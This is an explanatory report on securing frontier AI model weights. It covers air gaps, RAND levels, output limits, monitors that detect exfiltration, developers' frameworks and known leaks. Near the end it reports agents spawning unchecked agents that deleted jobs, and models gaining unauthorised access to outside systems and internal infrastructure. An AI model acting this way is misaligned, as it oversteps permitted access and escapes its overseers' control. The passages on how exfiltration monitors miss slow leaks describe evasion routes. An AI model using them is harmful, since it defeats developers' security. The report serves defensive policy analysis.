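At least one frontier model has already run on a classified network. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper processors and was then the nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in the world. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement, under which the company worked with Microsoft to install the model. Los Alamos shares the machine with scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, who use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

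In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort carried the model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer was still being used for general science at the time. Keating writes that it moved to the secure network in August, but the laboratory announced that month that it had moved "earlier this year".

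The installation shows that a company can hand a finished frontier model to a high-security site and that scientists there will find it useful. It is poor evidence that isolation protects weights, because OpenAI was selling access to o3 to the public at the time and so had other copies running on its own internet-connected systems. The classified network mainly protected the laboratory's secrets, including whatever its scientists typed into the model. The laboratory does not describe the network as air-gapped. OpenAI had also trained the model elsewhere, and training a new frontier model under such conditions would be a far bigger undertaking.

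### What gets past an air gap

Attackers have crossed air gaps before. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection, and most accounts suggest that it got in on a removable drive. Someone stealing weights would also have to get a very large amount of data out, which Stuxnet's makers didn't need to do to break machinery.

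Spies have taken data out of air-gapped networks before, though in files smaller than model weights. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of tools for attacking such networks, which spanned about 15 years. All of them were built for some form of espionage and used USB drives to carry data in and out. Four came to light in the first half of 2020.

Attacks on air-gapped systems have continued since that review. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that a group called GoldenJackal used tools designed for such systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021, then repeatedly targeted a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET thought it unusual for one group to deploy two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems in five years, given the skill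 this requires.

These cases show that a capable attacker can cross an air gap, but we can't estimate the success rate from them, because the list includes only the tools that somebody found and nobody publishes a count of failed attacks. The targets also differ from model weights in size. A diplomat's documents take up a few megabytes and can leave on a drive that someone was already going to carry. Weights take up terabytes, so a thief would need a large drive or a long time to move them, and either would give the defenders more chance to notice.

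ESET advises removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before it enters, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. A company that followed the SL5 draft could do this on most of its machines, but it couldn't ban drives altogether because it would need them to move models between enclaves. Those drives would be a target for theft because they would hold the model weights. The draft requires encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for them and leaves the details to the company. A law could be more specific and require, for instance, that the encryption keys never travel with the drives.

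A compromised supplier can get a tampered chip inside the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. They ask companies to vet their suppliers' suppliers, screen the people who design critical parts, and inspect important components with X-rays and electrical tests.

Inspection can easily miss altered chips when a company buys them by the hundred thousand. If one chip in every thousand had been altered and the company tested 500, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of picking even one altered chip, and the test might not detect the alteration. Using several suppliers reduces the risk for encryption devices, but few companies make chips that can train a frontier model. The air gap is still useful if an altered chip gets through, because the chip would need a way to send data out to its maker. It offers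 much less protection against a chip designed for sabotage.

Stray signals can also cross an air gap, which is why the draft requires shielding. It says an advanced model might deliberately vary a computer's emissions to communicate, but gives no example of this happening. Such signals generally carry little data, so they threaten encryption keys more than they threaten terabytes of weights. Losing a key is still serious if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights.

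### What the draft leaves open

The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Its background form imitates the one used for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that the law lets it consult. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new statutory powers. The law may therefore have to permit more thorough vetting before it can sensibly require it. It would also have to deal with foreign researchers and offices abroad, for which the draft has no equivalent checks yet, and with privacy rules in California and Illinois that may restrict monitoring employees.

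Doubts remain about whether long-distance lines can be secured, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, the company might have to bring its researchers to the data centre and carry large files between sites by hand. If legislators wrote the two-device rule into a statute today, they could be requiring a measure that its own designers aren't sure about.

The hardware may not be ready in time either. The draft requires AI chips that resist physical tampering and keep data secret even from the computer they are plugged into. No current commercial chip meets all of the draft's requirements, and manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a design, years before delivery. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the June 2026 edition, still lists the availability of suitable chips as unresolved, along with vetting and long-distance links. If a law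 gave companies less time than it takes to develop a chip, they would have to do without either the protection or the newest models.

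## How can weights be protected while a model serves customers?

Selling access to a model over the internet requires a live connection between customers and a machine that holds the weights, which an air gap rules out. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no publicly accessible systems on their air-gapped network. RAND accepted that commercial models have to be available online and looked for other ways to protect them, including measures to make the weights harder to reach and measures meant to slow the theft if an intruder does reach them.

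### Fewer copies, and two people to open them

Every copy of the weights needs protection because stealing any one of them is enough. At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies. Each new copy, such as one for another data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. No outside company's service would have access to the weights.

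Commercial success makes these rules harder to follow, because serving more customers takes more machines in more places. In February 2026 Anthropic was selling its main models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which sets out safeguards for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, which calls for at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. A law that denied outside companies access to weights would have to specify whether a cloud provider that owns the building and machines counts as an outside company.

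Approval by a second person protects the copies that remain. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's permission, which soon expires. RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that colleagues can see them and object.

Two-person approval works only if the second person pays attention and nobody can override the system. Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A law that requires two-person approval should specify whether an AI reviewer can replace one of the people. This matters most if the law is partly meant to stop an AI system from copying itself.

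Approval requirements also apply only to people. The servers that answer customers load the weights automatically, so an intruder who took over a server could access the weights without approval.

### Interfaces that return only answers

Customers need a model's answers but not its weights, so a developer can put the weights behind a simple program that accepts and returns text. Someone who steals a customer's password can then misuse the model but can't download its weights.

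An incident in April 2026 shows the difference between having access to a model and having its weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. The key gave access to one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The contractors did not get any weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document.

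Researchers inside the company need more than a model's text output, because adjusting the model requires running examples through it and sending corrections back. RAND suggests giving them two narrow functions. One returns the results of the model's last layer, and the other takes corrections for that layer and calculates the corresponding corrections for the inputs. Neither function returns the weights between the inputs and the last layer. RAND warns that the security team must still examine such functions closely, because code that never copies the weights directly may reveal them over many uses.

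The main burden falls on researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Popular software for this interpretability research, and for debugging, gives users full access to the weights and so fails RAND's test. These researchers would have to rebuild their tools or work in one of two other settings that RAND allows. One is an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave, and the other is a server that runs any code they like but strictly limits its output.

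These protections depend on the interface having no exploitable flaws. At SL4, RAND no longer considers ordinary software secure enough for the interface and calls for specialised hardware that supports a few simple requests and cannot run other programs.

### Shielding the weights from their own server

Encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way between data centres, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can do any arithmetic with them. On an ordinary server, an intruder with control of the operating system may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by making the AI chip a sealed compartment inside a server that nobody has to trust. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, it works as follows:

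1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip, where the rest of the server cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its own built-in software and signs the measurements with a protected key. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the attestation, and sends them only if the chip is genuine and is running approved software.
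4. The chip shuts the rest of the server out of its memory and then decrypts the weights.
5. It runs only programs with a valid signature, and encrypts its results before the server can touch them.

A frontier model needs many chips at once, so the chips also have to authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange.

RAND attached three conditions to its support for the technology. The compartment must withstand physical attack. The key that decrypts the weights must be generated inside the compartment and never leave it. The compartment must run only code that auditors have checked in advance and that outputs nothing except the model's response. The third condition is easy to overlook because attestation identifies the software on a chip but doesn't show that the software is safe. The arrangement also depends on the manufacturer, whose keys are used to authenticate every chip.

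According to the SL5 draft, chips on the market in March 2026 fell short of these conditions in several ways. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a security feature of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the protection. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control memory isolation and code verification itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. This is a serious gap for a developer that rents data centre space, because the people who can open the server cabinets work for another company.

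Current chips also cannot check whether operations that are harmless individually could leak data in combination. The draft mentions two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip confirm that tasks run in an approved order and does not trust the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole, which would not require a new chip but would take the developer more engineering work. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training and running large models.

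A statute that required only "confidential computing" would therefore allow chips with all these gaps. To rule them out, it would have to list the properties chips must have, and chips with some of those properties may not be for sale yet.

### How low does an output limit have to be?

RAND first recommends an output limit at SL3, for researchers who want to run their own code next to the weights. It suggests that less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights should be able to leave in a year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. (RAND equates this to about 100 bits a second, apparently by mistake, since it is about 111 bytes a second.)

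At 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would take about 3.5 gigabytes in a year. That is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model, well within the suggested limit of 1 per cent. But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently at half a byte per weight, a quarter of the space needed at two bytes. It also notes that having part of a model, perhaps 25 per cent, might already be dangerous, and that people will probably find further ways to reduce the size. It therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, 3.5 gigabytes is at least 3.5 per cent of the effective size, so RAND's example exceeds its own suggested limit.

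The personal quotas that RAND suggests are looser still. Up to, say, fifty approved researchers could each receive one gigabyte a month, or 600 gigabytes a year in total.

| Output allowed | Total per year | Share of a 1 TB model | Share if the effective size is 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 1 GB a month for one researcher | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 5% of the full model a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 50 GB | 5% | 50% |
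| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |

A rule that limited only each person's total would allow a group, or an intruder with the group's passwords, to remove the equivalent of the whole model in two months. The law would therefore have to cap the total across all users and connections. A cap of 1 per cent of the model's effective size would allow one gigabyte a year, or 20 megabytes for each of fifty researchers. That is about three million words of plain text, which is plenty for written results but very little for detailed recordings of what happens inside a model.

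At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every connection between the weights and the outside world. It wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a cable that cannot carry data any faster than the limit allows, because an intruder who controls the software can't speed up the cable. RAND's example of a limit is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, though it says more research is needed to choose the number.

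Such a limit would be unworkable for a popular online service. A 5 per cent limit on a one-terabyte model allows 50 gigabytes a year. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres every day. If 100 gigabytes a day were outgoing, the service would use up its yearly allowance in twelve hours. The developer could spread its customers over many separate installations, each with its own limit, but it would then have many more copies to guard, and the total amount of data that could leave would rise again.

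Differences in how models are used may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits, though RAND does not break the disagreement down by use. A cap that barely affects a researcher who wants a few test scores would shut down a service with millions of users, while a cap loose enough for that service might let an attacker extract the weights within days.

Thiergart and colleagues state that their hardware limit assumes the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs", and that a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. They leave the limit undecided, to be set according to the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. The assumption is reasonable for their network, because it has no public customers and systems that need large amounts of data can sit inside the enclave.

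The assumption could also fail if dangerous models become smaller. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte each. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a year, set with a one-terabyte model in mind, an attacker could copy out the smaller model in less than four months. RAND concedes that such limits may stop being workable if small models gain capabilities that are dangerous to spread. A regulator would need to base the limit on the smallest model the law protects and revise it as models change.

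Even RAND's strict SL5 standard allows up to 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, to leave a completely isolated network on physical media. The protection comes more from the reviewers than from the monthly cap, because several people must review and approve every transfer. Each disc or drive may also hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic already uses output limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls. It announced them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, among more than 100 security measures. Most of these measures followed good practice elsewhere, but the company described the egress controls as "preliminary" and more specific to protecting model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

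RAND wants limits that let out only a small fraction of the model in a year, whereas Anthropic wants to lower its limits until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. How low Anthropic's limits must go depends on how quickly the company detects an intruder. If a limit let out 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take ten days, or one day at RAND's effective size. That would be slow enough if the security team reliably noticed intruders within hours, but not if it took a month. The announcement gives neither the limit nor the detection time, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Claude.

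The company reported that limiting the data leaving its systems also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks, because it first had to find out what was leaving and why. It said that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and that the egress controls were a step towards this.

Anthropic's updates since then have been short. In its February 2026 risk report, it described the controls as "network-level restrictions" that make stealing several terabytes "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a more modest claim than its earlier aim of making theft "very difficult". In that description, Anthropic does not say whether hardware enforces the limits, as RAND would require at SL4. If software enforces them, they work only until an intruder takes over that software.

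The August 2026 report still lists egress limits among ten security controls, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version and did not say which six, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. In both reports, the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The controls are therefore good evidence that a company can run a large commercial service with some kind of output limit, but they provide little evidence about whether such a limit would stop a determined state.

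### Watching the traffic

When an output limit has to be loose, the developer depends more on noticing a theft in progress. At SL3, RAND asks for automated tools that flag sudden changes in the amount or pattern of traffic, and for staff who review a sample of that traffic. The tools have to add up each customer's activity over time, as well as activity across all customers, because each exchange may look normal on its own.

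At SL4, monitoring tools treat all traffic as suspicious unless it matches one of a few well-understood types, instead of searching for signs of trouble. The records go over a one-way hardware link to a separate system, so an intruder cannot erase them.

Stolen weights are easier to spot in traffic between a company's own machines, which do much the same things every day, than in the answers sent to customers. Customers ask for computer code, poetry and tables of numbers in dozens of languages, so almost any output could be legitimate. A filter that judges answers by how they look will either block honest customers or miss a careful thief. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to check whether the model generated a given answer.

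### Checking whether the model wrote the answer

Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the server and tries to smuggle the weights out inside answers that look normal. Their defence compares the server's answers with those from a second computer. Language models choose words partly at random, but the software derives its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, question and seed should choose almost exactly the same words. If the customer received something else, the server may have altered the answer.

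Tampering with a model's output is hard to detect because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change a word even when nobody has interfered. Rinberg and colleagues developed two ways to estimate how plausible it is that the model produced each word without interference, and used them to calculate how much information an intruder could still get out unnoticed.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent, slowing a theft by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model whose service sends out roughly that much data every day, they estimate that a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief needed only a tenth of the data, as RAND advises developers to assume, the theft would take about 20 days, which might still give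 a security team enough time to find the intruder by other means.

The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate of up to 1 in 100, but its introduction gives 1 in 10,000. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that had to investigate the false alarms.

The method assumes that the checking computer is trustworthy, so Rinberg and colleagues give it separate, isolated hardware and its own software. That computer has to run the model, so the developer must guard another copy of the weights. The check also can't help if the model's intended behaviour includes revealing its weights, because the checking computer would produce the same answer.

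Rinberg and colleagues describe the extra cost of checking a model's answers as minimal. But a computer can typically process a finished text three to ten times as fast as it can write one, so checking every answer would take very roughly a tenth to a third of the computing time used to write it. Because the same check also reveals ordinary server faults, it might recover some of its cost.

A thief who takes very little at a time may never produce a single answer suspicious enough to trigger an alarm, while a system that reacts to every oddity will eventually flag a server that isn't leaking anything. An October 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), addresses both problems by adding up weak evidence over many answers.

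The monitor from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first estimates from trusted traffic how often honest answers contain certain kinds of mismatch. It then keeps a score that starts at 1. When mismatches become too frequent, each new one multiplies the score by more than 1, and each answer without one multiplies it by less than 1. The rules ensure that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever pushing the score to 200, where the alarm sounds. The researchers allow another 1 in 200 for errors in the estimation stage, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

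They tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model. Against an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, the monitor raised the alarm every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest stream. They also tested the earlier detector, setting it to raise the alarm at the first highly suspicious word because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence over time. With that setting, it never detected the same attacker and raised a false alarm on every honest stream.

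Against a better-informed attacker, the new monitor's results ranged from certain detection to none within 250 answers, depending on the model and on how fast the data leaked. The amount of harmless mismatch varied widely between models, and more of it makes theft harder to detect. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the model, the server software and the mix of customers' questions stay as they were during the learning stage. A commercial developer changes all of these often and would have to recalibrate the monitor each time. Both studies used open-weight models in experiments, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a large commercial service.

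Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can reduce leaks by this route but cannot prevent them entirely, because the server has to answer requests. The leaks they failed to detect might be too slow to steal a whole model, but an encryption key is small enough to get through. A developer therefore has to keep its keys where the server cannot reach them, for instance in the separate key store that the SL5 draft requires inside each AI chip.

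## What protection do AI developers promise and report today?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but none claims in its framework to have reached SL4 or SL5 or to keep its weights behind an air gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet protect weights against states that exploit previously unknown flaws.

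In most of these frameworks, the company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add security once a model has them. These promises were voluntary at first, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

### Anthropic's promise and its exclusions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, calls for stronger protection once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures, which include filters on dangerous requests and security for the weights. It may replace individual measures as long as the protection stays at least as strong. Anthropic's levels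 are separate from RAND's, despite the similar names.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says ASL-3 security protects weights against most criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This protection does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines these insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

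An employee therefore needs no special skill to count as sophisticated, and Anthropic's claim of protection excludes the people best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic claims less protection against insiders than SL3 is meant to provide. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access would still hinder a dishonest employee acting alone.

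The risk report also describes measures against stolen passwords and infected laptops. Staff devices run only approved software, people with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved networks. These are sensible defences against criminals, but the weights remain on connected systems.

For more dangerous models, the policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or when models can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top AI research teams. Anthropic itself promises less. For the weapons threshold, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the research threshold,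 it will complete ambitious security research projects and keep detailed records of its AI development.

SL4 may also be too low to meet the industry recommendation's aim. Anthropic wants developers to show, once AI research is automated, that even attackers backed by "top-tier states" could not gain much by stealing weights. RAND designed SL4 for such states' standard operations and SL5 for their top-priority operations. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority.

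### Three years of revisions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023. These made the main changes to weight security:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised ASL-3 security that would make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; promised to pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced lists of required measures with a general standard; specified which attackers ASL-3 covers |
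| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, where version 2.1 had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for states |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Turned requirements for future models into industry recommendations; added regular risk reports and dated goals |

Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 measures alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and called the list non-binding. The measures included decoy model-weight files to catch intruders and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. A company can update such a list quickly as threats change, but outsiders can't hold the company to any particular item.

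Anthropic's exclusion of insiders made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the exclusion in the policy's change log. The weapons threat it was concerned about involved many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was a more likely cause than theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. But a single thief can give a model to any number of people, as the LLaMA leak showed. The argument is stronger for theft by a spy who keeps the weights secret than for theft by an employee who posts them online.

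Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its security policy weakened the promise for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required at least an ASL-4 security standard, designed to stop theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed such a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. The 2026 policy replaces the requirement with a recommendation of comparable security for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations on its own.

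Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The change is stronger evidence than OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July 2026 that competition weakens voluntary security, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards, it would wait until its own were at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either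 situation applies.

Disclosure has become stronger. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months and an outside review of its procedures about once a year. An outside review of the risk report itself is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

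Anthropic can still change the policy whenever it wants. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Anthropic's work on isolated networks

Anthropic is also experimenting with much stricter isolation. *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, records that in February 2026 the company proposed a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. In April it gave itself until 15 May to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines.

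On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to install them in its real systems, but had prioritized other work over the matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The update does not say whether those environments will be air-gapped or how much productivity was lost in the prototypes. The productivity loss matters to legislators because the burden on research is one of the main objections to requiring isolation.

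Anthropic's wider security programme may finish too late for the models that need it most. In its roadmap, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security at data centres to the list, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic also writes there that AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for the industry once they can.

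### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

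OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. A model reaches the self-improvement threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework does not specify which attackers the controls should stop, so nobody outside the company can match its promise to one of RAND's security levels. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this omission, asked OpenAI to publish results from penetration tests, and pointed out that the company had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capabilities.

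That omission became more pressing in 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for hacking, and that the company was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Other programs read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt dangerous activity. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. It guards more directly against a model breaking out than against a person stealing it.

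OpenAI can revise its framework without outside permission. The 2025 version also allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. This may improve security, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how secure the weights already are.

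### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry and don't mean that Google has reached those levels. Google says that its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

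Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta promises to withhold it, limit access to a core research team and protect it against hacking and exfiltration. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta promises to stop development. But at this higher threshold it promises protection against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which lets Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker security.

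In its August 2025 framework, xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The claim describes existing protection and does not depend on a model reaching a dangerous capability. The company does not offer the same assurance against states.

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered | RAND level |
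|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Most non-state attackers, but not insiders with access to weights | None claimed; SL4 recommended to the industry for later models |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Not specified | None claimed |
| Google DeepMind | Several dangerous capabilities, including automated AI research | Those matching the recommended level | SL2 to SL4 recommended |
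| Meta | Significant help with a catastrophic attack | Not specified | None claimed |
| xAI | None; the claim applies generally | Motivated non-state attackers | None claimed |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe 2025 editions of their frameworks, which the companies may have since revised. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

A promise to protect weights matters less for Chinese developers that publish them. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it would need to protect them only before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but it does not bind companies such as Moonshot.

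### What outsiders think the levels are

The best-known outside estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart, 2025). She said a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some developers were "at a much lower security point". She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the companies do not publish this information.

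Thiergart also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules out laptops at SL2, so any company that did this had not fully met even that level. Her estimate is now eighteen months old, and at least Anthropic has added security measures since. She is well informed because she works closely with developers, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security and named no company when she gave the levels.

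Anthropic's account from August 2026 fits her general picture, since it still excludes the strongest attackers and many insiders. It also gives reasons to expect that protecting the weights will become harder. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is adding computers at suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. As developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its normal service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

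The Institute for Security and Technology thinks developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, unless they change course. If that is right, a law that took effect only when a model crossed that threshold would leave too little time for the construction and new chips that SL5 requires.

### What has leaked so far

The 2023 LLaMA leak is still the clearest case of one of these five companies losing control of a leading model's weights, and the leaked copy came from outside Meta's systems. Other known failures exposed documents, code, accounts or internal systems, but there are no reports that anyone took a frontier model's weights.

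Rivals can learn what a company is working on from leaked documents, but they cannot use them to run its models. In March 2026, documents about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model leaked. They described it as the company's most capable model yet, according to *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026). Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers and does not contain the model. According to Thiergart, the Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of passing secrets to Chinese companies had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

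A stolen account lets someone use a model until the company notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors with a key to Mythos Preview, and that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes and found no breach of its core networks.

The quick response is reassuring, but the contractors could use the model for two weeks. An intruder with that much time on the weight servers might copy a whole model despite an output limit.

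Anthropic's monitoring missed another problem inside the company. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks. One of these deleted many other jobs. ai.rud.is reports that staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to check.

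Some failures involve models acting outside their test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test set-up left the models connected to the internet. The models reached those systems over the internet, but their weights stayed where they were.

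OpenAI's July 2026 incident came closer to the weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company's agents compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later removed researchers' copies of the main model's weights, which suggests that it had not met RAND's SL3 requirement to keep weights in a few central places.

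The public record is probably incomplete. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024.

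## What do laws and government agreements require now?

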